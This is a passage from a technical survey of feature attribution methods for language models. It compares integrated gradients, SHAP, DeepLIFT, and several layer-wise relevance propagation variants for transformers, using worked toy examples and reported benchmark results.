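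The chain-rule argument shows that any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives complete scores, and each path defines its own method. In the redundancy example, if a path raises the first word to full strength before changing the second, the first word reaches the cap alone and gets all the credit, (1, 0). The opposite order gives (0, 1). SHAP averages over all such orders, while the straight line raises both words together.

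Sundararajan and colleagues say that only path methods always satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, citing a 2004 theorem by Friedman about dividing a project's cost among its users. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. The gate at (1, 1) shows why a path that isn't straight fails, since raising $x_1$ first gives the first word 0 and the second word 1, even though their roles are identical.

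But Sundararajan and colleagues also note that an average over several paths can meet every axiom. SHAP is such an average, so the axioms don't determine a single answer. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, (1, 0), and SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2). They concede that a preference for either seems "somewhat subjective". Their practical objections to SHAP are the amount of computation it needs and its use of inputs that mix baseline values with actual ones, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

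### How much the axioms leave open

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the standard axioms force methods towards similar answers. Their argument starts with a function of one feature. The dummy axiom (which they call sensitivity) gives every other feature zero, and completeness then gives the remaining feature the whole change in output. A linear function is a sum of such one-feature functions, so the linearity axiom fixes its scores too. Any smooth function is a linear part plus a curved remainder $R$, so every method that meets these three axioms must return

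$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R)$$

Here $x_0$ is the point around which the function is expanded into those two parts, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $x_0 = x$ and a zero baseline, the first term is gradient × input. Methods can differ only in how they score the remainder. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that these scores are small when the function has little curvature, provided that the method gives nearly equal scores to functions with nearly equal values. Integrated gradients doesn't always meet this condition, because functions with nearly equal values can have very different gradients. Its scores for the remainder still shrink with the curvature, however.

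Some text models are this close to linear. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) compared five methods on a shallow network for film reviews and found them all equivalent, as if each word contributed independently of its context. For strongly curved functions, the theorem constrains the attributions much less. In the gate, one path gives (6, 0), another gives (0, 6) and the straight line gives (3, 3), and all of these satisfy the three axioms.

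Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the completeness and dummy axioms are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity. The gate example suggests instead that the axioms constrain the scores tightly where the methods would have agreed anyway and loosely where words interact. An impossibility theorem also limits what complete and linear methods can guarantee.

### DeepLIFT: one backward pass instead of many

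Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, address the same problem as integrated gradients, the zero gradient beyond a cap. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on the baseline as well as the input and records every neuron's value in both runs. It then goes backward through the network once. At each nonlinear function it replaces the gradient with the slope between the two recorded points, the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input:

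$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}$$

Under this rule, called the rescale rule, weighted sums keep their ordinary weights. As in backpropagation, DeepLIFT multiplies these slopes along each route from an input to the output and adds the products. The input's score is this sum multiplied by the input's change from the baseline.

The redundancy example computes $1 - \max(0, 1 - s)$ with $s = x_1 + x_2$. The term $1 - s$ goes from 1 at the baseline to −2 at the input, a change of −3, and the maximum goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The slope is therefore $(-1)/(-3) = 1/3$, whereas the gradient was zero. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so each word's multiplier is 1/3 and the scores are (2/3, 1/3), the same as with integrated gradients.

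The two methods agree here because the slope between two points is the average gradient between them, and the function has only one nonlinear step. When several steps follow one another, DeepLIFT multiplies their averages, while integrated gradients averages their products. The outcome can then depend on how a network happens to be built. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues uses two networks:

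$$f = \max(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2))$$
$$g = \max(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2))$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ give equal outputs for every input, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ but (2, −1) for $g$, so it violates implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad and SHAP satisfy this axiom.

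How serious this is depends on the purpose of the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could produce either network by accident, for example because of the random starting weights, and that such accidents shouldn't change an explanation. This is convincing if the attribution is meant to explain the function. But for someone who wants to know how one particular network arrived at its output, the difference between $f$ and $g$ matters, and an attribution that doesn't reflect it is incomplete.

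Shrikumar and colleagues also point out that their own rule, like integrated gradients, gives all the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to the smaller input. They regard this as misleading because both inputs matter, so they offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately to come closer to SHAP.

Multiplication is the bigger obstacle for transformers. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's results are usually close to those of integrated gradients, but not in recurrent networks whose gates multiply one signal by another. The rescale rule covers only functions of a single input, so it doesn't apply to products. If a program uses the ordinary gradient for products, the gate example gets (6, 6) again and completeness fails. Transformers have the same problem in every layer, because attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors.

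### No embedding means "no word"

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline. They recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. A two-class text classifier can't fully meet the second condition because its two probabilities add up to 1 even for a meaningless input. The scores will leave out the part of the output that the classifier already gives for the baseline.

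A slightly wrong baseline can change the scores considerably. Suppose the vector chosen for "no word" carries some positive evidence, so that the baseline in the redundancy example is (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0). The baseline output is then 0.5, and the output reaches the cap a fifth of the way along the line. The scores become (0.3, 0.2), so their total has halved, and the first word's score is 1.5 times the second's instead of twice as large. If the baseline is (1, 0), both scores are zero.

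Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They admit that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a word of no importance would, in the limit, have an embedding of zero. The user still has to decide which tokens to replace. For their translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues zeroed the embeddings of all tokens except the start and end markers.

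Another common baseline is the padding token, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length. Potts uses it for a BERT-style classifier, leaving the special tokens at either end in place. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that padding has no trained meaning, so its embedding could be close to some words and far from others by accident. He makes the same objection to a vector of zeros.

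Enguehard prefers the mask token because BERT learned to accept it in place of any word, so it should be about equally close to all words. This is a reasonable argument, but a mask means "some word belongs here", which is different from no word at all, and a classifier doesn't see masks while it learns its final task. Some models, including GPT-2, have no mask token, so Enguehard uses padding for them instead.

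A fourth candidate is the vocabulary's entry for unknown words, which *More Than Words* used to simulate dropping a token. In a model with a whole-word vocabulary, this entry stands for all rare words and gets plenty of training. BERT's tokenizer can split nearly any English word into known pieces, so the unknown token seldom appears in BERT's input, and its embedding has much the same problem as padding. Even when the embedding is well trained, it represents a rare word rather than a missing one.

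Enguehard compared padding and mask baselines on three models (BERT, the smaller DistilBERT and the related RoBERTa) and three film-review datasets. One of his measures, comprehensiveness, is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the top-scoring 20 per cent of words are removed. For integrated gradients on BERT and the SST2 dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.235 with the padding baseline and 0.345 with the mask baseline. Gradient × input, which uses neither token, scored 0.092 both times, so the gain evidently came from the baseline rather than a change in the test.

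### Paths that step through words

Even with a good baseline, the points on a straight line between the embedding of "superb" and the baseline are generally not the embeddings of any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that gradients at these points may be unreliable because the model was trained only on real word embeddings. Their method bends the path so that it passes close to word embeddings.

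For each token, the method searches the nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor word. Every coordinate has to move steadily towards its baseline value, so the method keeps only those coordinates of the anchor that lie between the current word and the baseline. It replaces each of the others with a small step from the current word. Suppose the word is (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0) and the anchor (1.5, 1.2), and the path has ten steps. The 1.5 stays, but 1.2 lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so 0.9 takes its place, and the next point is (1.5, 0.9). The search then continues from the anchor. The score adds up gradient times step along the path:

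$$\text{DIG}_i(x) = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k)$$

Because of the adjustments, the points lie near words rather than exactly on them. For DistilBERT on SST2, their average distance to the nearest word was 0.229, compared with 0.344 for points on the straight line.

Sanyal and Ren used the same three models, the same three review datasets and a padding baseline. They report that their method beat the existing ones in eight of the nine combinations. This overstates its advantage, because on BERT at least one older method did better on each of the three datasets in the sufficiency test, which keeps only the top-scoring words and measures how much probability is lost. In a separate study, people ranked the discretised explanations above those of integrated gradients as justifications of the prediction, but this measures how plausible the explanations seem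 to people, not how accurately they describe the model.

The paper's own checks cast some doubt on its explanation for the gains. Closeness to words correlated only weakly with the test scores, at 0.32 on average. Anchors picked at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement on IMDB and about 65 per cent on another dataset, so the search for neighbours contributed fairly little. Adding midpoints to the path made the sum more accurate, cutting the completeness error from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent, but slightly worsened the test score.

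Enguehard's comparison is more damaging to the discretised method, which beat ordinary integrated gradients on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations with a padding baseline but lost in all nine with a mask baseline. Much of its original advantage therefore seems to have come from the weakness of padding as a baseline. Work on curved paths has continued, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another path that stays close to words. It reports better results than existing methods on almost all of its measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

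### One word at a time

Enguehard points out that the straight line also changes all the words at once, so the intermediate sentences may mean something quite different from the original. His method, sequential integrated gradients, keeps every other word fixed and moves only word $i$ between the mask and its true embedding. It repeats this for each word, then rescales the scores across the sentence.

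With the mask baseline, this method had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations, and ordinary integrated gradients had the best in the other two. With padding, it was best in all nine. These are the results for BERT on SST2:

| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.235 | 0.345 |
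| Discretised | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | 0.393 | 0.392 |

The method is slow because it needs a separate path for every word. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT took about five days on one graphics card. With 10 points per path instead of 50, the method takes about as much computation on a sentence of average length as ordinary integrated gradients with 250 points, and it still did better (0.373 against 0.352).

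Enguehard takes these results as evidence that interpolated sentences should stay close to the original meaning. But completeness applies to each of the one-word paths separately, so before rescaling a word's score is

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

This method is leave-one-out with a mask. Ancona and colleagues had already written leave-one-out as a path integral in which only one feature changes. The gradients along the path add up to the same difference in output whatever the intermediate points are, so how close those points are to the original meaning can't affect a word's score. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the ranking within a sentence. One forward pass per masked word, plus one for the full sentence, would give the exact ranking that the method approximates with many gradients. Enguehard's comparison doesn't include plain leave-one-out.

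This makes the good results less surprising, because comprehensiveness also measures the effect of removing words. Ordinary integrated gradients is not tied to leave-one-out in this way, and on some text models the two barely agree. The sequential method also loses completeness for the whole sentence, as Enguehard acknowledges. With zero as the baseline, its scores before rescaling are (6, 6) for the gate and (0, 0) for the redundancy example.

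## Shares of the output passed backward: layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output by working backward through its layers. It starts with the chosen logit, gives each neuron in the last layer a share of it, divides each share among the neurons one layer down, and continues until it reaches the input embeddings. A neuron's share is its relevance, and a token's score is the sum of the relevances of its embedding entries. LRP takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients takes dozens, and the user doesn't have to choose a baseline.

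The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer add up to the output:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_j R_j^{(1)} = \dots = f(x)$$

Here $R_j^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, and layer 0 is the input. Conservation applies to each layer, whereas completeness puts a similar condition on the input scores alone. Different sets of scores can still satisfy conservation. In the gate example, (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 6) all add up to the output of 6, so the scores depend on the rule that LRP uses for each type of step.

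### The epsilon rule

Most steps in a network are weighted sums, $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of neuron $j$ in proportion to what each input contributed to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small positive number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. To see the rule at work, take a two-layer network without biases at $x = (2, 1)$:

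$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2) = 4, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 3x_1 - 2x_2) = 4, \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2 = 12$$

The hidden neurons contribute 8 and 4 to the output, so these are their relevances (ignoring $\varepsilon$). The two inputs contribute 2 each to $h_1$, so each gets half of its relevance of 8. The inputs contribute 6 and −2 to $h_2$, whose value is 4, so their shares of its relevance are 6/4 and −2/4.

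| | From $h_1$ | From $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The term $\varepsilon$ matters when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron adds 5 and −4.999, its value is 0.001, and without $\varepsilon$ the two shares would be 5,000 and −4,999 times its relevance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the shares shrink to about 50 and −50 times its relevance, but $\varepsilon$ then absorbs almost all of the neuron's relevance.

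Biases absorb relevance too. If $h_2$ has a bias of 4, its value rises to 8 and the output to 16. The inputs still get 10 and 2, and the remaining 4 goes to the bias. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, point out that the original method counts a bias as an extra neuron, so conservation formally holds. The word scores still add up to 12 when the output is 16. Some versions of LRP divide the bias's share equally among the inputs, which would give (12, 4) here. That restores the total but doubles the score of $x_2$ because of a constant unrelated to $x_2$.

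In the redundancy example, if the cap is written as $1 - \max(0, 1 - s)$, with $s = x_1 + x_2$, the maximum is 0 at (2, 1). The whole output then comes from the bias, the constant 1, and the words get (0, 0). The result can change if the programmer writes the cap as a single step, $\min(1, s)$. LRP usually applies the identity rule to a function with one input and one output, which passes all the relevance on to the input. Under this rule, the sum $s$ gets a relevance of 1, and the words get (2/3, 1/3), as with integrated gradients.

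In a network of weighted sums and functions that replace negative numbers with zero, LRP's epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input. In the two-layer example, multiplying the gradient (5, 2) by the input (2, 1) gives (10, 2). The methods can differ at steps such as multiplication and normalisation, where special LRP rules can replace the gradient with something else.

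### From pixels to gates

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to compute how much individual pixels contributed to an image classifier's predictions. Arras and colleagues extended it to text in 2016, with a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Such a network applies the same weighted sums to every short window of neighbouring words and keeps the largest result of each, so the epsilon rule applies to nearly all of its computation. When Arras and colleagues deleted words in order of their scores, LRP was better than the gradient at finding the words the classification depended on.

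Recurrent networks needed a new rule. An LSTM, the most common type before transformers, reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory, which it controls with gates. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to let more or less of it through. In 2017 Arras and colleagues assigned all the relevance of such a product to the signal and none to the gate. In the gate example, with $x_1$ as the gate, this rule gives relevances of (0, 6).

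The reasoning is that the signal carries the content and the gate only regulates how much of it passes. This is harder to accept for a word whose function is to modify other words. If "hardly" lowers the score of "hardly superb" only by closing a gate, it gets no relevance through that gate, however much it changes the output.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), one of the first papers to apply LRP to transformers, used it to measure which attention heads mattered rather than to score words, and stopped the backward pass at the layer under study.

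### Where gradient × input fails in a transformer

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found two steps at which gradient × input breaks conservation in a transformer.

Attention is one of them. A token's vector affects an attention head's output directly, through the weighted sum, and indirectly, through the attention weights. Gradient × input counts both effects in full, as it does in the gate example. In a head, the error can be positive or negative. For centred inputs, its size depends on the covariance between the tokens' vectors and their attention scores (the numbers that go into the softmax). Ali and colleagues expect this covariance to be nonzero in practice, because the scores are computed from the vectors.

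The damage is worse in the normalisation steps. LayerNorm, the version in BERT, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Ali and colleagues derive how much relevance survives:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\delta + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. With a variance of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, only a millionth is left. This happens because doubling all the inputs leaves the normalised outputs practically unchanged. The output therefore has almost no slope in the direction of the input, and the sum of the gradient × input scores is exactly that slope.

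Suppose the inputs to LayerNorm are (3, 1). Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so LayerNorm returns (1, −1). A small change to either input leaves the first output at 1, so gradient × input gives both inputs a score of 0 for that output. If we instead treat the standard deviation as a constant, the first output is $(x_1 - x_2)/2$ and the scores are (1.5, −0.5), which add up to the output of 1.

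Ali and colleagues use this trick for both steps. Their method, CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the standard deviation in LayerNorm as a constant, and the attention weights too. A head then becomes a plain weighted sum of value vectors, and the epsilon rule applies:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{a_{ji} v_i}{\sum_k a_{jk} v_k}\, R(o_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is the head's output at position $j$, $a_{ji}$ is the attention weight from $j$ to $i$, and the formula applies to each vector entry separately. The queries and keys receive no relevance. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) points out that this is the LSTM rule with the attention weight as the gate.

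### Constant weights or equal shares

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP leaves out how the model decided where to attend. Their alternative, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of a product equally among its factors. For attention, half goes to the value and half to the attention weight. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the attention scores $z$ and on to the queries and keys:

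$$R(z_i) = z_i \left( R(a_i) - a_i \sum_k R(a_k) \right)$$

For example, suppose an attention head has two tokens with scores of 2.1 and 1.0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the tokens' values are single numbers, 1 and 5, the head's output is $0.75 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 5 = 2$.

| | CP-LRP: value | AttnLRP: value | AttnLRP: attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.79 |
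| Token 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | −0.41 |

CP-LRP gives the first token a positive relevance because its value is positive. But this token also receives three quarters of the attention, which leaves only a quarter for the second token, whose value is much higher. If we mask the first token, all the attention goes to the second and the output rises from 2 to 5. AttnLRP's negative relevance for the first attention score reflects this competition, which CP-LRP cannot capture.

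When AttnLRP passes the attention weights' relevance of 1 back through the softmax, the scores receive −0.41 and a hidden bias absorbs the other 1.41. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that part of a softmax's output doesn't come from its inputs, since it returns equal positive shares even when they are all zero. The relevance of each score also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to both attention scores leaves the weights and the head's output unchanged but changes the scores' relevances from −0.79 and 0.375 to −1.16 and 0.75.

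Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance causes a bigger problem, because an attention score of zero can then get a nonzero relevance, which the epsilon rule in the next step divides by zero plus $\varepsilon$. In one example from Achtibat and colleagues, the relevances from two earlier rules of this kind reached about $10^{15}$, while those from CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

The feed-forward blocks also need a rule because, in BERT and many other transformers, they use GELU, a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. At an input of 1, GELU returns 0.84 but its gradient is 1.08, so gradient × input inflates the relevance by 29 per cent. AttnLRP uses the identity rule for GELU. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of CP-LRP had no LRP rule for it because they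 used such rules only inside the attention blocks.

| Step | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | In proportion to contributions | Same | Same, with $\varepsilon$ |
| GELU | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient in early versions | Identity rule |
| Attention weight times value | Full relevance to both | All to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax in attention | Ordinary gradient | No relevance reaches it | Formula above |
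| Division by the standard deviation | Loses nearly everything | Constant divisor | Constant divisor |
| Gate example, $x_1$ as gate | (6, 6) | (0, 6) | (3, 3) |
| Redundancy example, cap built with a bias | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

### Turning gradient × input into LRP

Nobody has to program these rules layer by layer, because deep-learning software has a command, usually called "detach", that keeps a number's value in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the standard deviations, then run ordinary gradient × input on the modified network. In the gate example, detaching $x_1$ turns the function into $2 \cdot x_2$. Its gradient is (0, 2), and multiplying that by the input (2, 3) gives (0, 6).

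The identity rule works the same way. For a function $g$ and an input $z$ other than zero, we can write

$$g(z) = z \cdot \left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{detached}}$$

The value is unchanged, but the slope is now $g(z)/z$, so gradient × input passes on exactly the relevance that came in. AttnLRP's equal split only requires halving the gradients at each multiplication. The gate's gradient of (3, 2) becomes (1.5, 1), and the scores become (3, 3).

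The softmax rule needs no change, because gradient × input already applies it. The derivative of weight $a_k$ with respect to score $z_i$ is $a_i(1 - a_i)$ if $k = i$ and $-a_k a_i$ otherwise. Putting these derivatives into gradient × input gives the AttnLRP formula. AttnLRP is thus gradient × input with corrections to multiplication, normalisation and the feed-forward nonlinearity. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form of LRP on forecasting models and averages the absolute relevances over many samples to estimate how much each input matters in general.

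### Results on language models

Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP by replacing every word in a sentence with an unknown-word token, then restoring the real words from most to least relevant. The score is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as words are restored, so a method scores well if the words it ranks highest raise that probability quickly.

| | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
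| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Almost all the gain in this test comes from the LayerNorm rule. The attention rule alone made the result on IMDB slightly worse. It helped more in a second test on SST-2, which removed the least relevant words first and measured how much the output changed. The error there was 2.10 for gradient × input, 1.78 with the LayerNorm rule and 1.56 with both rules. The evidence is therefore stronger for treating normalisers as constant than for treating attention weights as constant.

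They also applied the method to a public DistilBERT classifier for film reviews, to see whether it treated male and female names differently. The relevances of the two groups had similar distributions. But the names that pushed most strongly towards "positive" were common Western male ones, such as "lee" and "barry", and those that pushed most strongly towards "negative" included "chan" and "castro". Researchers usually look for such bias by swapping names in template sentences. Ali and colleagues avoided this because the templates may be unlike anything in the training data. They therefore did not directly test whether changing a name would change the classification.

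Achtibat and colleagues tested larger models. For LLaMA 2 with 7 billion weights, they replaced tokens once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, then measured the area between the two resulting curves. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, they checked how often the top-scoring token was part of the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question.

| | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, next word | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
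|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP has the highest score in every column, although on Flan-T5 it ties with a method that combines attention weights with gradients. Its lead over CP-LRP is largest on Mixtral, which sends each token through a few of several parallel feed-forward networks and uses additional softmaxes to choose them. CP-LRP ignores softmaxes, so it misses more of the computation in this model. The answer test measures only plausibility, because the model may also rely on words outside the answer.

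LRP produces relevances for all the neurons between input and output as a by-product, and Achtibat and colleagues checked some of these by intervening in the model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic". AttnLRP singled out a neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. When the researchers switched it off and amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons can steer the prediction, but many neurons that played no part in the original answer would probably also affect the output if strongly amplified.

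### Relevance for word positions

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that all of these methods overlook a word's position. BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding before the first layer. If one entry of the sum is 0.8, with 0.6 from the embedding and 0.2 from the position vector, and that entry has a relevance of 4, the epsilon rule gives 3 to the word and 1 to the position. Reporting only the 3 breaks conservation. But Ali and colleagues had used the summed vectors as the input in their conservation test, so for a model like BERT the new rule can simply separate two amounts that a token's score already contained.

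The rule changes more in models such as LLaMA, which have no position vector at the input. Instead, each layer of LLaMA rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, a method called rotary encoding. AttnLRP treats the rotations as constants. Bakish and colleagues treat them as inputs and give them half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys. They score each token by adding its positive relevances as a word to its positive relevances as a position in every layer.

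One argument for the new method, PA-LRP, uses a tiny model whose output depends only on where the tokens are. The matrices that would process the tokens' content are all zero, so the standard rules assign a relevance of zero to every token. PA-LRP's gains over AttnLRP are modest. On film reviews with LLaMA 2, PA-LRP scored 0.796 in the word-restoring test and AttnLRP scored 0.779. For next-word prediction with LLaMA 3, the scores were 0.562 and 0.559. Position relevance alone scored 0.771 on the film reviews, nearly as high as AttnLRP.

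Some of the gain seems to come from how PA-LRP adds up the relevances. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, its score on film reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Because PA-LRP discards the negative relevances, its final scores no longer add up to the output, even though restoring conservation was part of the motivation.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

New network designs bring new types of layer, and LRP software has needed a rule for each. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) notes that AttnLRP's own software supports only a few models and requires a modified copy of each. The paper's system, DynamicLRP, defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as adding and multiplying arrays. It applies them to the computation graph, the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps to compute gradients.

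This record doesn't contain everything LRP needs. Dividing the relevance of $c = a + b$ requires the values of $a$ and $b$, but the software doesn't store them because the gradient of a sum is 1 whatever its inputs are. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then divides the relevance and applies the rules for the steps it passed while searching.

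Lee and Millan Arias report that their rules covered 99.92 per cent of 31,465 operations in 15 designs, including speech models and Mamba, a non-transformer language model. On reading-comprehension questions, the top-scoring token was correct in 93.7 per cent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1 per cent for Flan-T5-large.

Wide coverage doesn't settle which rules are right. One proposed rule for addition divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the inputs. If $a = 6$, $b = -2$ and their sum has a relevance of 4, the epsilon rule gives 6 and −2, whereas the absolute-value rule gives 3 and 1. Both conserve the total, but the second pair doesn't show that $b$ lowered the sum. Assigning relevance one operation at a time also makes the scores depend on how a program breaks a formula into steps.

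### Three factors and two bracketings

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's equal split has this problem. For example, the product $x_1 \cdot x_2 \cdot x_3$ is 24 at (2, 3, 4). If a program computes it as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the equal split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the program computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

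| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, either way | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The function is the same in both cases, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does. This happens because the factors are split into pairs. Achtibat and colleagues derived their rule for any number of factors, and applying it once to all three gives (8, 8, 8). You and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for attention, propagating relevance through larger blocks at once, but they don't develop it.

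To see whether the flaw matters outside a toy formula, they built two small attention networks without softmaxes to classify handwritten digits. The networks had identical weights and differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, where a perfectly invariant method would give 1. The correlations between AttnLRP's scores and leave-one-out were 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

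Standard transformers have a softmax between these two multiplications, so a program can't regroup them, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The proof therefore shows that the rule has a defect, but not how much the defect distorts the scores of an ordinary language model.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

For ordinary transformers, You and colleagues compared attributions with leave-one-out on two BERT classifiers, one for the short film-review excerpts of SST and one for full IMDB reviews. They masked one token at a time and correlated the change in the predicted class's logit with each method's scores. They also removed tokens in order of relevance. Their separation score is the average logit when the least relevant tokens are removed first minus the average when the most relevant are removed first, so higher is better.

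| | SST: correlation | SST: separation | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but on IMDB the two agree with it about equally well. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. They explain that the softmax rule relies on the slope at the current scores, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token altogether. In the two-token head, however, passing relevance through the softmax was necessary for AttnLRP to show that one token lowered the output.

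The experiment can't isolate the effect of the softmax, however, because CP-LRP also gives the value vectors all the relevance instead of half, and either difference could explain the gap. You et al. tried switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in only some layers. On SST, switching layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve did, and they take this to mean that the error arises in the middle and later layers. Their IMDB results don't fit that explanation, because switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best results, about 0.30, came from switching the first seven to nine.

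AttnLRP separates relevant from irrelevant words slightly better than CP-LRP on SST, at 0.83 against 0.79, but CP-LRP separates them better on IMDB. The SST result is weak evidence for AttnLRP because the measure is very sensitive to details. Using CP-LRP in every layer except the first gives 0.98 on SST, and adding the first layer lowers this to 0.79.

A stronger reply is that leave-one-out is a disputable standard. Its scores don't add up to the output in either of the two small examples, so a method that divides up the output should disagree with it there. In You and colleagues' own results, leave-one-out separates relevant from irrelevant words less well than either version of LRP, and much less well on IMDB. Part of the IMDB gap may come from the test, which removed tokens in blocks of 16 while leave-one-out scored them one at a time. But long reviews also tend to be repetitive, and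 removing one word at a time underrates words that have a substitute elsewhere in the text.

The figures for integrated gradients also need caution. You et al. rescaled each set of scores to add up to one, which reverses the ranking of the words when the original total is negative. This could turn agreement into disagreement for some texts and pull the average correlation towards zero.

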